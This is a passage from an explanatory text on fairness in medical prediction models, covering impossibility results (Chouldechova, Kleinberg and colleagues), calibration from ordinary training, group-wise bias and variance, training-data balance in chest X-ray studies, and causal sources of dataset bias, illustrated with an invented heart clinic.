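*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that this reversal holds generally when groups differ only in prevalence. The best model without access to group membership then has equal error rates but is miscalibrated within groups, while the best model with access is calibrated within groups but has unequal error rates. If the disease also looks different in the two groups, the model without access no longer has equal error rates either. If other features reveal the group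 almost perfectly, withholding the group label makes little difference, because those features provide nearly the same information.

### Chouldechova's identity

The conflict between error rates and predictive value follows from a short piece of counting. Take N patients with prevalence p. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for positive predictive value. The model correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) sick patients and wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × FPR healthy ones. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Therefore

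N × (1 − p) × FPR = N × p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

and dividing by N × (1 − p) gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If a test has the same PPV and FNR in two groups with different prevalence, its false positive rates in those groups must be proportional to their prior odds of disease. The rates can be equal only if the test produces no false positives. With a PPV and sensitivity of 80% in both sexes, the false positive rate would be 20% in the men of the example and 7% in the women.

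*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used the identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, which developed the score, replied that the label had the same predictive value in both groups. Both claims were true. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so equal predictive values and equal false negative rates would have required a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

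Paulus and Kent give the example of a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Its positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are correct) is 50% in a group where 20% of patients have the disease, and about 63% in a group where 30% do. For positive and negative results to be as likely to be correct in one group as in the other, the false positive rate in the group with more disease would have to rise from 20% to about 39%.

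### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Chouldechova's identity is about yes-or-no flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the risk scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- Sick patients have the same average score in both groups.
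- Healthy patients have the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem is that all three can hold only if the groups have the same prevalence or the score predicts perfectly.

To see why, let y be the average score of the sick patients in a group and x the average score of the healthy ones. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to its prevalence, so

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

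which rearranges to x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y). If x and y are the same in two groups with different prior odds, the equation can hold in both only when 1 − y is zero. Then y = 1 and x = 0, so every sick patient scores 100% and every healthy patient scores 0%.

In the example, the calibrated model gives sick men an average score of 68% and sick women 47%. Healthy men average 32% and healthy women 18%. Women therefore look healthier than men, on average, among both the sick and the healthy.

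Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can nearly meet all three conditions only if prevalence is nearly equal between the groups or prediction is nearly perfect. Their closing example is a disease that more women than men carry, and they remark that the trade-off is a fact about risk estimates, "not a fact about medicine". It would also apply to a doctor who estimated risks without a computer.

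### Why ordinary training favours calibration

Developers who use empirical risk minimisation have in effect already chosen among these conditions. Of the 350 women with the finding, 200 are ill. If a model gives all these women the same risk, the average squared error is lowest when that risk is 200/350, or 57%. The logarithmic penalty described earlier is lowest at the same value. A model that can tell these women from the men with the finding will therefore predict 57% for the women and 80% for the men, even without a fairness constraint.

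Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, turned this into a general bound. Define a group's calibration gap as the average distance between its members' scores and the disease rates observed at those scores. Define excess loss as the model's average loss minus that of the best possible predictor, which knows every feature and the patient's group. For squared error,

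calibration gap in a group ≤ 2 × √(excess loss / the group's share of patients)

The model that cannot tell the sexes apart has an excess loss of 0.0075. Since each sex makes up half of the patients, the bound allows a gap of 25 points for each, but the actual gap is 8 points. The bound is looser for smaller groups. At the same excess loss, it would allow a gap about three times as large for a group with 5% of the patients. A model with a low average loss may therefore still be poorly calibrated for a small group.

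Ordinary training thus produces calibration within groups only under certain conditions, and Liu and colleagues list three: the set of formulas must be flexible enough, there must be enough records, and the features must roughly reveal the group. The earlier heart-clinic formula was not flexible enough because it used a single age increase for both sexes. The model that uses only the finding fails the third condition.

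The same training also makes average scores unbalanced. Liu and colleagues show that, for the best possible predictor, the imbalance among people with the same outcome is at least the product of two numbers: the share of variation in the outcome that the features leave unexplained, and the average distance of a group's prevalence from the overall prevalence. In the example these are 0.62 and 0.125, so the average scores must be out of balance by at least about 8 points. The bound is zero if prediction is perfect or prevalence is equal across groups, the same two exceptions as in the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

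Liu and colleagues tested this on census data from 48,842 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. Ordinary logistic regression was close to calibrated by gender and by race, and only slightly less so when they removed the group variable. With more training data, a given score came closer to meaning the same thing in each group, but the imbalance did not shrink.

Calibration often comes from training alone, so it is weak evidence that a model is good. If 50% of men and 25% of women have a disease, a model that gives every man a 50% risk and every woman a 25% risk is calibrated within each group, but it can't help a doctor decide which men to treat.

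### Research from 2025 and 2026

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) extends these results to the requirement that a model flag the same share of each group. The flagged share is p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate, where p is prevalence. If two groups have equal error rates but different prevalence, their flagged shares can match only if sensitivity equals the false positive rate, which makes the model no better than flagging people at random. In the example, flagging everyone with the finding means flagging 50% of men and 35% of women. Bargh and colleagues advise checking whether prevalence differs before using equal shares as a test of fairness.

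Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, measure how much equality a useful model has to give up. For yes-or-no decisions, their inequality is

sensitivity − FPR ≤ (gap in flagged shares + largest gap in error rates) / gap in prevalence

Flagging everyone with the finding gives 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 on the left side. On the right side, the gap in error rates is zero, so dividing the gap in flagged shares by the gap in prevalence gives 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.60. The example therefore meets the limit exactly, and no other rule could separate the sick from the healthy this well with smaller gaps.

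Smola and Smola prove the theorem in their title, that no finite list of satisfied criteria can certify a model as fair, because some further criterion will always detect a difference between the groups. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on how they define "fair". They measure the remaining unfairness by how far the two groups' data differ, so it reaches zero only if the groups are statistically identical. On that measure, a disease that is more common in men because of their hormones counts as unfairness in the data. A doctor has no reason to accept that, although the theorem is still a good warning against treating a completed checklist as proof of fairness.

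Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, describe how to remove the conflict when people change their behaviour in response to a classification. An institution can adjust its penalties or rewards until the groups behave alike, which makes prevalence equal, although the same decision may then need to have different consequences for different groups. This might work for tax compliance, but it cannot work where the difference comes from hormones or pigment, because incentives don't change them.

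### Screening, diagnosis and rationing

Because the criteria conflict, developers have to choose one for each use. Paulus and Kent base the choice on whether the patient and the person making the decision want the same thing. In diagnosis they usually do, because both want an accurate estimate. Calibration within groups matters most in diagnosis, and a diagnostic model should normally include sex as an input if it improves the estimate. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, also say the choice depends on the clinical use, and they focus on calibration for clinical risk models.

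The choice is less clear in screening. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most when a positive result only leads to a second look. A missed cancer is a serious harm, and another scan may do a healthy patient little harm. But these are also reasons to set a low threshold, which may by itself narrow the gap in false negative rates. At a threshold of 30%, the calibrated model in the example finds 80% of sick patients of both sexes. If a gap remains, closing it means recalling women at a lower risk than men, and healthy women then have the extra scans and biopsies.

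Simple rules raise the same problem. Starting breast screening at the same age for everyone, for example, gives unequal results for Black and white patients. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) cites American research which found that screening would have to start ten years earlier for Black patients than for white patients to reach similar detection rates.

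A developer can also bring error rates closer together by setting a separate threshold for each group, such as 60% for men and 50% for women in the example. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested an automated version of this method in eight evaluations, including one in healthcare. It reduced disparities in 9 of 14 cases where they had been large, and increased them in 3 of 4 where they had been small. In the other five cases with large disparities, the method reduced them when Narla excluded very small groups or set the thresholds on data held out from training.

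Rationing differs from diagnosis because patients compete. If a hospital gives scarce treatment places to the patients with the highest scores, every patient would benefit from a higher score. Suppose it has 500 places for the 2,000 patients in the example. If it ranks them by correct risk, every place goes to a man with the finding, and 400 of those men are ill. A lottery among everyone with the finding would give women about 206 places, but only about 353 of the people chosen would be ill.

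The lottery therefore wastes 47 places to give sick men and sick women the same chance. I don't think either policy is simply correct, and calibration can't be used to decide between them. A sick woman who loses her place to a man with the same test result has a real complaint, because her only disadvantage is that fewer other women are ill. The case for equal false negative rates is strongest here. When a high score leads to something the patient wants to avoid, such as involuntary commitment, false positive rates deserve similar attention.

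### Whether unequal error rates show unfairness

Many medical studies treat a gap in error rates as bias. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines bias as a difference in performance for or against a group. It focuses on sick patients whom a model labels healthy, since they may receive no treatment when they most need it, whatever the cause of the error, and a hospital that checks only calibration may never notice them.

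But differences in prevalence alone can produce such gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a difference of about 20 points in underdiagnosis between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. It also reports that groups with more underdiagnosis tended to have less overdiagnosis. A single threshold produces this pattern when one group has more disease, as very old patients generally do. If a model were simply less accurate on one group's X-rays, both kinds of error should be more common in that group. The pattern doesn't prove that prevalence caused the gap, because a model that systematically underestimated one group's risk would also produce it.

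Pfohl and colleagues suggest a way to separate these explanations. An analyst reweights the whole population so that its risk scores have the same distribution as the women's, then compares the model's error rates in the reweighted population with its error rates among women. For the calibrated model in the example, sensitivity at the 60% threshold is zero in both, so the difference in risk explains the whole gap between the sexes. For the model that cannot tell the sexes apart, sensitivity is 74% in the reweighted population and 80% among women, so the test detects a fault even though the model's error rates are equal between the sexes. The test would not detect the useless model that gives everyone their group's average risk, so an analyst also needs to check how well the model ranks patients within each group.

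*Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) also examines whether clinical risk factors explain differences in performance between groups. It still counts a difference as unfair if the factor behind it is linked to the group through selection rather than biology, or is unrelated to lung cancer risk.

An unequal error rate is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the model is biased. An analyst can calculate how large a gap the difference in prevalence would produce, and a model with a larger gap has some other fault. The calculation relies on accurate records of prevalence, and these will be wrong if doctors have missed more disease in one group.

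In the example, 250 sick women go untreated even though the gap is fully explained. Lowering the threshold for women would do more harm than good, but a better test would help. If the clinic adds a second finding that is equally informative and independent of the first among both sick and healthy patients, a woman with both findings has odds of 4 × 4 × 1/3, or a risk of 84%, and a man with both has a risk of 94%. At the 60% threshold, the clinic now treats 64% of sick patients and 4% of healthy patients in each sex. On the earlier scale of benefit and harm, the result rises from +250 to +290 for men and from zero to +115 for women.

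## When a group has too few patients to learn from

A dataset can match the target population and still include too few women to learn from. The invented heart clinic has records of 800 men and 200 women, and a formula with a single age increase for both sexes fitted the men better because the average error depends mostly on them. Apart from this averaging problem, estimates for the women are less reliable because estimates from few records vary more from one sample to the next. For a group with n records and a true disease rate of p, the typical error of the observed rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.3 percentage points for the 400 men aged 70 and 4.3 for the 100 women aged 70.

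If the dataset grew in the same proportions, men would dominate the average as much as before, but the estimates for women would become more stable, because stability depends on the number of women rather than their share. A group can therefore be a small part of a dataset and still have enough records to learn from.

### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a model's error in each group into three parts. Imagine that the research team could draw many samples from the same population and fit a model to each one. For squared error,

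error in a group = noise + squared bias + variance

Noise is the error that remains even when every patient's predicted risk is correct, because a patient with a 25% risk either has the disease or does not. Bias and variance here are the statistical quantities defined earlier, applied to the predicted risks, so a biased prediction is not necessarily unjust.

For the heart clinic's 1,000 records, the parts are as follows, in squared percentage points and averaged over the two ages.

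| Formula | Sex | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One age increase | Men | 1,850 | 1 | 4 | 1,855 |
| | Women | 1,175 | 16 | 8 | 1,199 |
| Separate age increases | Men | 1,850 | 0 | 5 | 1,855 |
| | Women | 1,175 | 0 | 12 | 1,187 |

The men have the larger total error under both formulas because their disease rates are closer to 50%, which makes their outcomes harder to predict. But the one-increase formula estimates the women's risks less accurately, with 24 squared points of avoidable error against 5 for the men. Someone who compared only the totals would wrongly conclude that it works better for women.

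A more flexible formula reduces bias. More records from the group and a simpler formula both reduce variance. None of these changes reduces noise, which falls only if doctors measure something new that helps separate the sick from the healthy, like the second finding in the earlier example. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, a model can have equal errors across them only if its developers add information or accept worse predictions than the best available.

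The remedies for bias and variance can conflict. Separate age increases remove the women's bias but raise their variance from 8 to 12, because the formula no longer uses the men's data to estimate how ageing affects women. With 1,000 patients, the separate increases still leave women with less avoidable error overall. With 100 patients, only 20 of them women, every variance would be ten times as large, and the one-increase formula would have less avoidable error for women (92 squared points against 118). The two formulas have equal avoidable error for women at about 260 patients, and below that number the one-increase formula has less, despite its bias. Chen and colleagues found the same problem in preliminary tests, where fitting a separate model to each group raised the error rates of both.

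Outside invented examples nobody knows the correct risks, so researchers have to estimate the parts indirectly. One method is a learning curve. Chen and colleagues trained models on samples of increasing size and fitted each group's error with the formula

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of records and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. Suppose the error is 0.10 + 1/√n in both sexes. With 400 men and 100 women, the error is 15% for men and 20% for women. With 25 times as many of each, it is 11% and 12%. The gap falls from five points to one although women are still a fifth of the data.

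Chen and colleagues found a similar result when predicting high income from census records. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. Their fitted curves predicted that, even with unlimited data, gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and about 8 in false positive rates would remain.

Group size explained less in their study of deaths in intensive care, which used doctors' and nurses' notes on 25,879 adults. White patients made up 71% of the data, but Hispanic patients, at 3%, had the lowest error rate. Disease rates cannot fully explain the differences either, because Hispanic and Black patients had similar death rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but very different error rates.

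### Other causes of unequal performance

Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) apply this split to medical data in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*. They point out that having few records can increase a group's bias or variance but never its noise. They also list several causes of unequal performance that recruiting more patients alone would not fix.

| Cause | Effect | Possible remedies |
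|---|---|---|
| The same findings imply different risks in different groups | Bias | Separate models, or measurements that explain the difference |
| The formula is too simple for groups whose findings differ | Bias | A more flexible formula |
| A very flexible formula has few records from a group | Variance | More patients, or a simpler formula |
| The disease is harder to predict in one group | Noise | Better measurements, or a different prediction task |
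| Labels are wrong, or the sample is unrepresentative | Bias and misleading test results | Better labels, or methods that allow for the errors |

A disease can be harder to predict in one group for several reasons. Ultrasound images of the abdomen are poorer in obese patients. Hormone levels fluctuate more in women, which makes a diagnosis harder if it depends on hormones that nobody measured. Older patients more often have several diseases at once. In such cases, an algorithm can equalize error rates only by making predictions worse for the easier group, which is known as levelling down.

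A flexible formula may still work poorly for a small group. Neural networks, the very flexible formulas used for images, can recognise a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, so in principle a network could apply the best rule for each sex. Petersen and colleagues explain that training may not find those rules, because there may be too few examples of the smaller group and because minimising the average error favours the larger group.

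### Chest X-rays with different shares of women

The most direct way to study how a group's share of the training data affects a model is to change that share and train the model again. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues did this in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), using two public collections of chest X-rays, NIH and CheXpert. They trained networks to recognise up to 14 diseases, with images from women making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training set. The training set stayed the same size, and both sexes had the same number of images of each disease.

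When only a quarter of the training images came from one sex, the average AUROC for patients of that sex was significantly lower than with balanced training. This result became a standard argument for balanced datasets. But in the same experiment, the researchers found no significant difference, for patients of either sex, between balanced training and training on that sex alone. Replacing half of the women's images with men's therefore did not measurably worsen the results for women. Either the remaining 24,000 or so images of women were enough, or the men's images were nearly as informative. We can't tell which from this experiment, because the total number of images was fixed and the number of women's images fell along with their share.

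Petersen and colleagues note that the models of Larrazabal and colleagues recognised pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, less well in women than in men even when trained only on women. They suggested that breast tissue might obscure the lungs, which would make this a presentation difference and a source of noise.

Weng, Bigdeli, Petersen and colleagues (2023) tested that explanation in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*. They used the same two collections but kept only one image per patient, because some patients had as many as 184, and repeated images of one person add less information than images of different people. They trained networks on sets that were 0%, 50% or 100% women and tested each network on equal numbers of men and women.

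If the shares of men and women in the training data were the only cause of unequal performance, the networks should perform better on whichever sex makes up most of the data. This did not happen for most of the diseases. In the NIH images, the networks recognised pneumothorax better in men whatever the share of women, but in the CheXpert images they recognised it better in women. If anatomy were the cause, they should have done better on the same sex in both hospitals' collections.

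Weng and colleagues then cropped out the lower two-fifths of every X-ray, which removed the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, and the gap remained. They also tested each pneumothorax network on the collection it wasn't trained on. A large gap appeared only on the NIH test images, whichever collection the network was trained on. The cause therefore probably lies in the NIH images, patients or labels. There were also signs that some "no finding" labels were wrong, particularly in NIH.

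This is good evidence that breast tissue is not the main cause in these two collections, but it does not rule out a smaller effect. Cropping also removes the lower part of the lungs, and a modest anatomical disadvantage could exist in both collections while something else outweighs it in one. The more important result for a developer is that changing the share of women could not close a gap that depended on the test data.

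### Groups that are far apart inside the model

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied why a group's share matters so much in some datasets and hardly at all in others. They used chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, online comments and handwritten digits. They first trained a model on a random part of each dataset, then trained it further (fine-tuned it) on eleven versions of the remaining data. Across these versions, one group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, while the total number of examples stayed the same.

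For each group, they measured balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) and fitted a straight line relating it to the group's share of the fine-tuning data. A slope of 0.05 means that balanced accuracy rises by 5 percentage points as that share goes from 0% to 100%. The slopes ranged from about 0 to 0.14.

| How the data were split | Slope, chest X-rays | Slope, skin lesions |
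|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.004 | 0.058 |
| Age | 0.009 | 0.049 |
| Angle of the X-ray | 0.034 | – |
| Collection the image came from | – | 0.129 |
| At random | 0.000 | −0.010 |

Splitting the skin images at random gave a slope of −0.010, so a difference of about one point in these images may be due to chance. The effect of sex is well above that level in the skin images but close to zero in the X-rays.

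Three common explanations did not consistently predict the slopes across the datasets: that a group was rare in the initial training data, that the model initially performed poorly on it, or that it had few positive cases. The distance between groups in the model's internal representation was a better predictor. This representation is the list of numbers that a network computes from an image just before its final decision. If sick women and sick men produce similar lists, and so do healthy women and healthy men, a decision rule learned from one sex should work for the other.

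Alloula and colleagues measure the separation by total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the shares of two groups that fall in any one region of the representation. It is 0 if the groups are indistinguishable and 1 if they do not overlap. They calculate it separately for patients with and without the disease. If the distance is at most ε in both cases, and two models share the same representation but learned their final step from different mixtures of groups, then

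change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

where both changes are absolute values. The reasoning is short. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the share of a group that a model classifies correctly can differ from the share for everyone by at most ε. This applies to both models, so the two changes can differ by at most 2ε. The bound is loose, since even a distance of 0.05 would permit a ten-point difference.

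The argument works for balanced accuracy but can fail for plain accuracy if disease rates differ. A group's share of the training data can then matter even when the disease looks identical in both groups. Suppose again that a finding occurs in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones in both sexes, so that ε is zero, but that 50% of men and 10% of women have the disease. A model flags patients with a risk above 50% and does not use sex. If it is trained only on men, it gives patients with the finding a risk of 80% and flags them. If it is trained only on women, it gives them a risk of 31% and flags nobody. Its accuracy for men is 30 points lower in the second case (50% rather than 80%), while overall accuracy in a population with equal numbers of each sex is only 10 points lower.

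The difference in prevalence may have contributed to the steeper slope for sex in the skin images, where 11% of lesions were malignant in one sex and 22% in the other. It probably does not explain the whole effect, because AUROC, which needs no threshold, also changed more in the skin images (a slope of 0.032, compared with 0.002 in the X-rays).

The initial training of the models fine-tuned without women had already included women, which may explain why the result for sex in the X-rays was near zero, contrary to what Larrazabal and colleagues found. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch, the link with separation remained and some effects were up to ten times as large. The evidence that separation causes the sensitivity is still thin. In one test, they forced the groups about 13% closer together, and the slope fell from 0.01 to zero.

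Variety within a group matters too. Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex for Abdominal Organ Segmentation*, trained networks to outline organs, using body scans of only men or only women. In one dataset, performance on men's kidneys fell by about 6% when the training scans came from women. In another, performance on women's left kidneys was about 1% better when the training scans came from men. The researchers suggest that the men's scans contained a wider range of organ shapes. In the first dataset, the standard deviation of kidney volume was 80 millilitres in men and 69 in women. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the split of error, because varied examples can reduce variance for everyone.

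Petersen and colleagues describe a similar result from their earlier work on diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Raising the share of women while keeping the total fixed slightly improved performance for both women and men. Their explanation is that the best rule was much the same for both sexes, but the women's data may have been less noisy.

### When equal shares are not the best shares

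When a developer can choose how many patients of each sex to recruit, an even split is best only under special conditions. If the heart clinic used separate formulas for men and women and recruited 500 of each, the variance would be 7.4 squared points for men and 4.7 for women, because the men's rates are closer to 50% and need more records to estimate precisely. Equal variance would require about 611 men and 389 women.

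Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, found the same pattern in simulations. They made a task harder for one group by reversing some of its training labels, then varied each group's share of the training data. The harder the task became, the larger the share that group needed. The mixture with the smallest gap between the groups also had the highest overall accuracy.

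Claucich and colleagues also tried two real sets of images. For recognising cloudy areas of the lung in CheXpert, the best mixture was 40% men and 60% women, although the gap under equal shares was already small. For recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, the best mixture was 80% men and 20% women, which reduced the gap by 3.4 points and raised overall accuracy by about half a point compared with equal shares. The researchers defined the harder group as the one with worse results under equal shares, but they acknowledge that a group could instead do worse because its sampled images vary less. The results therefore support trying unequal shares but do not establish why they work.

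*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows mathematically that when one formula is fitted jointly to two groups, recruiting patients from either group can help both. If the input measurements vary in the same way in both groups, the expected loss from having limited data is the same for each, even if one group supplied far more records.

### Adding, reweighting or removing patients

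The heart clinic can try several remedies. The table gives the typical error in predicted risk, in percentage points, from bias and variance together.

| Training data | Formula | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 men, 200 women | One age increase | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Same, with each woman counted four times | One age increase | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| 200 men, 200 women | One age increase | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 800 men, 800 women | One age increase | 2.9 | 3.1 |
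| 800 men, 200 women | Separate age increases | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 800 men, 800 women | Separate age increases | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Counting each woman four times makes the single age increase fairer to women, but it can't make up for their small number because it adds no new patients. Deleting 600 men helps women slightly less and doubles the error for men. Even recruiting 600 more women makes predictions worse for men if the formula still uses a single age increase, because that increase moves further from the men's true one. Using separate age increases for men and women helps women more than reweighting or deletion does, without making predictions worse for men. Once the formula is flexible enough, recruiting more women improves predictions for women and leaves those for men unchanged.

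Reweighting can do better than this in practice. *EQPO* (2025) describes a way of training clinical reasoning models that gives more weight to rarer groups. It improved performance in 25 of 33 demographic groups, including some of the largest, compared with the same kind of training without the weights. The weights rose with the square root of a group's rarity. Weights proportional to rarity made training unstable, probably because it then relied heavily on few records.

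Artificial images can sometimes add information that copies cannot. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) limited one sex to at most 100 or 1,000 images in a skin-disease dataset. Repeating the rare images narrowed the gap only slightly. When the smaller group had at most 100 images, adding generated images raised sensitivity for dangerous conditions by 27% relative to the ordinary model. The image generator had also been trained on unlabelled photographs of other patients, so it had more information than the labelled records contained.

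Another way to reduce variance is to average the predictions of several models, known as an ensemble. Claucich and colleagues averaged up to 20 networks that differed only in their random starting values and the order of random steps during training. Accuracy rose in both groups, usually more in the one with worse results. But the benefit is not reliable. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* reports that ensembles help some groups more than others in face and medical images, and *OxEnsemble* (2025) notes that they sometimes widen the gap between groups. Averaging networks trained on the same patients also cannot remove the error that comes from which patients happened to be sampled.

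Adding patients from a group helps most when the model's error on that group is still falling as its numbers grow, and when the group's disease looks different enough that other patients are a poor substitute. It helps little when the model represents the groups almost identically or when the remaining error is noise. Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned two large X-ray models and found that balancing the training data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by the angle or type of X-ray raised average accuracy within groups by two or three points. They warn that ethnicity may still matter, since they compared only white and non-white patients.

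Balancing the groups can lower performance when the total number of patients is fixed and the added patients replace more informative ones, as the kidney scans suggest. It can also lower performance when one rigid formula has to fit groups that need different ones. Recruiting more patients without discarding any avoids the first problem, and using a more flexible formula avoids the second.

A learning curve for each group can indicate which case applies before anyone pays for recruitment. If the women's error is much lower with all 200 women than with 100, more women will probably help. If it has levelled off, the developer should check for wrong labels or bias in the formula, or look for better measurements. But this test also needs enough women. A sensitivity of 80% measured on the clinic's 30 sick women has a typical error of about 7 points, compared with 3 points for its 200 sick men.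 A small group may therefore have too few records to show that the model works poorly for it.

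## Telling physiology from selection and labelling

A dataset may show a low disease rate among women because fewer women are ill, because sick women are less likely to reach the clinic, or because doctors miss the disease in the women they see. Collecting more records in the same way would produce the same rate, so a developer has to find out how the records came about.

### A causal definition of bias

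Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, sort such explanations by cause. They divide what a medical image contains into two parts. Disease features, such as the irregular edge of a mole, are effects of the illness. Group features, such as the colour of the skin around it, reveal something about who the patient is. A dataset meets their "no-bias" criterion if group features add nothing to the prediction of the label once the disease features are known:

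P(label | disease features, group features) = P(label | disease features)

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) uses the same equation to define an unbiased distribution. The equation describes the data, not a model's mistakes. If it does not hold, even a model that learned the data perfectly would predict different risks for two patients with the same signs of disease.

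A real difference in prevalence usually violates the criterion. In the earlier example, where half of the men and a quarter of the women were ill, a patient with the finding had an 80% risk of illness if male and 57% if female. Sex therefore adds information to the finding, so by this definition the dataset is biased, even though every diagnosis is correct and the sample represents the patients. The criterion would hold only if the finding identified the sick perfectly, or if nothing in the records revealed a patient's sex.

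Jones and colleagues call a causal pathway from group to label "fair" if a model should use the information it carries, and "unfair" if a model should ignore it. Failing the criterion is only a reason to ask which kind of pathway is responsible, so they do not conclude that developers should remove every difference between groups.

### Fair and unfair examples

A group can be linked to the label through the disease itself, through its signs, or through the way people record it. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, define the three differences formally. With Z for the true condition and a and b for two groups, they are

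prevalence difference: P(Z | a) ≠ P(Z | b)

presentation difference: P(disease features | Z, a) ≠ P(disease features | Z, b)

labelling difference: P(label | Z, a) ≠ P(label | Z, b)

*No Fair Lunch* gives a fair and an unfair example of each.

| Difference | Fair example | Unfair example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Older patients more often have Alzheimer's disease | Some racial groups have worse access to skin clinics |
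| Presentation | Breast density changes how cancer looks in men and women | Some regions refer patients for ultrasound later than others |
| Labelling | Doctors consider age when they diagnose osteoporosis | Software labels X-rays less accurately when the report is in Spanish |

A model that predicts patients' outcomes from brain scans should use signs of age, because age is a recognised risk factor for Alzheimer's disease in any hospital. In the skin example, a model predicts biopsy results from photographs. Every result may be correct, but the disease rate in the data for each racial group also depends on who managed to see a dermatologist.

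Poor access distorts a group's recorded disease rate when attendance depends on both group and illness, for example if people with poor access come only once they are seriously ill. If half of all women stayed away from a clinic, whether sick or healthy, women would be underrepresented in its data, but the disease rate among those who came would be unchanged.

In regions where patients are referred late, the same disease is more advanced by the time they are scanned. A model can learn to recognise a region from the quirks of its scanners and adjust for the usual stage of disease there. Its predictions will then be wrong if the referral policy changes. Differences in breast density do not result from referral policy. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that density varies between groups of women, which can make cancer harder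 to diagnose in some of them.

The osteoporosis example is less clearly harmless than the other fair examples. Doctors may give two patients with similar scans different diagnoses because one is older, which is sensible if the disease is more common at that age. But such labels can exaggerate a true difference. Suppose doctors in the earlier example diagnosed the disease only when a patient's risk was at least 60%. They would diagnose all 500 men with the finding and no women, so the recorded rates would be 50% for men and 0% for women, when the true rates are 50% and 25%. Jones and colleagues accept the osteoporosis labels on the condition that the hospitals using the model apply the same diagnostic criteria. The model would then be consistent with the doctors, but its estimates of the disease could still be wrong.

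### Three explanations for the same records

Jones and colleagues say that observational data alone cannot distinguish the fair from the unfair example in each pair. For example, of the 1,000 women described earlier, 250 have a recorded diagnosis, 200 with the finding and 50 without it. Another 150 have the finding but no recorded diagnosis. At least three explanations fit these counts exactly.

In the physiological explanation, a quarter of women have the disease, and doctors examine everyone and make no mistakes.

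In the selection explanation, the clinic serves 1,500 women, half of them sick. All 750 healthy women come for check-ups, but only 250 of the 750 sick women do. As before, the finding occurs in 80% of the sick women who come and 20% of the healthy ones.

In the labelling explanation, 400 of the 1,000 women are ill, and doctors miss 150 of them, at the same rate whether or not they have the finding. The counts then match only if the finding occurs in 5% of healthy women instead of 20%.

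| Explanation | Share of women who are ill | Share of women with the finding who are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Physiology | 25% | 57% |
| Selection | 50% | 80% |
| Labelling | 40% | 91% |

A model trained on the records would estimate the risk for a woman with the finding at 57% in all three cases. This estimate is far too low if doctors are missing the disease. If selection is the cause, 57% is right for women who come to the clinic but too low for women in general.

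Some outside knowledge narrows the choice. A developer who knew that 20% of healthy women have the finding could reject the labelling explanation as described here. But the developer cannot get that fact from the records, because they do not show which undiagnosed women are healthy. The title *No Fair Lunch* refers to this dependence on outside knowledge. Every method for measuring or correcting bias relies on a causal assumption, and someone can always construct a different causal account that fits the same data but makes the method inappropriate.

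### Would the difference persist?

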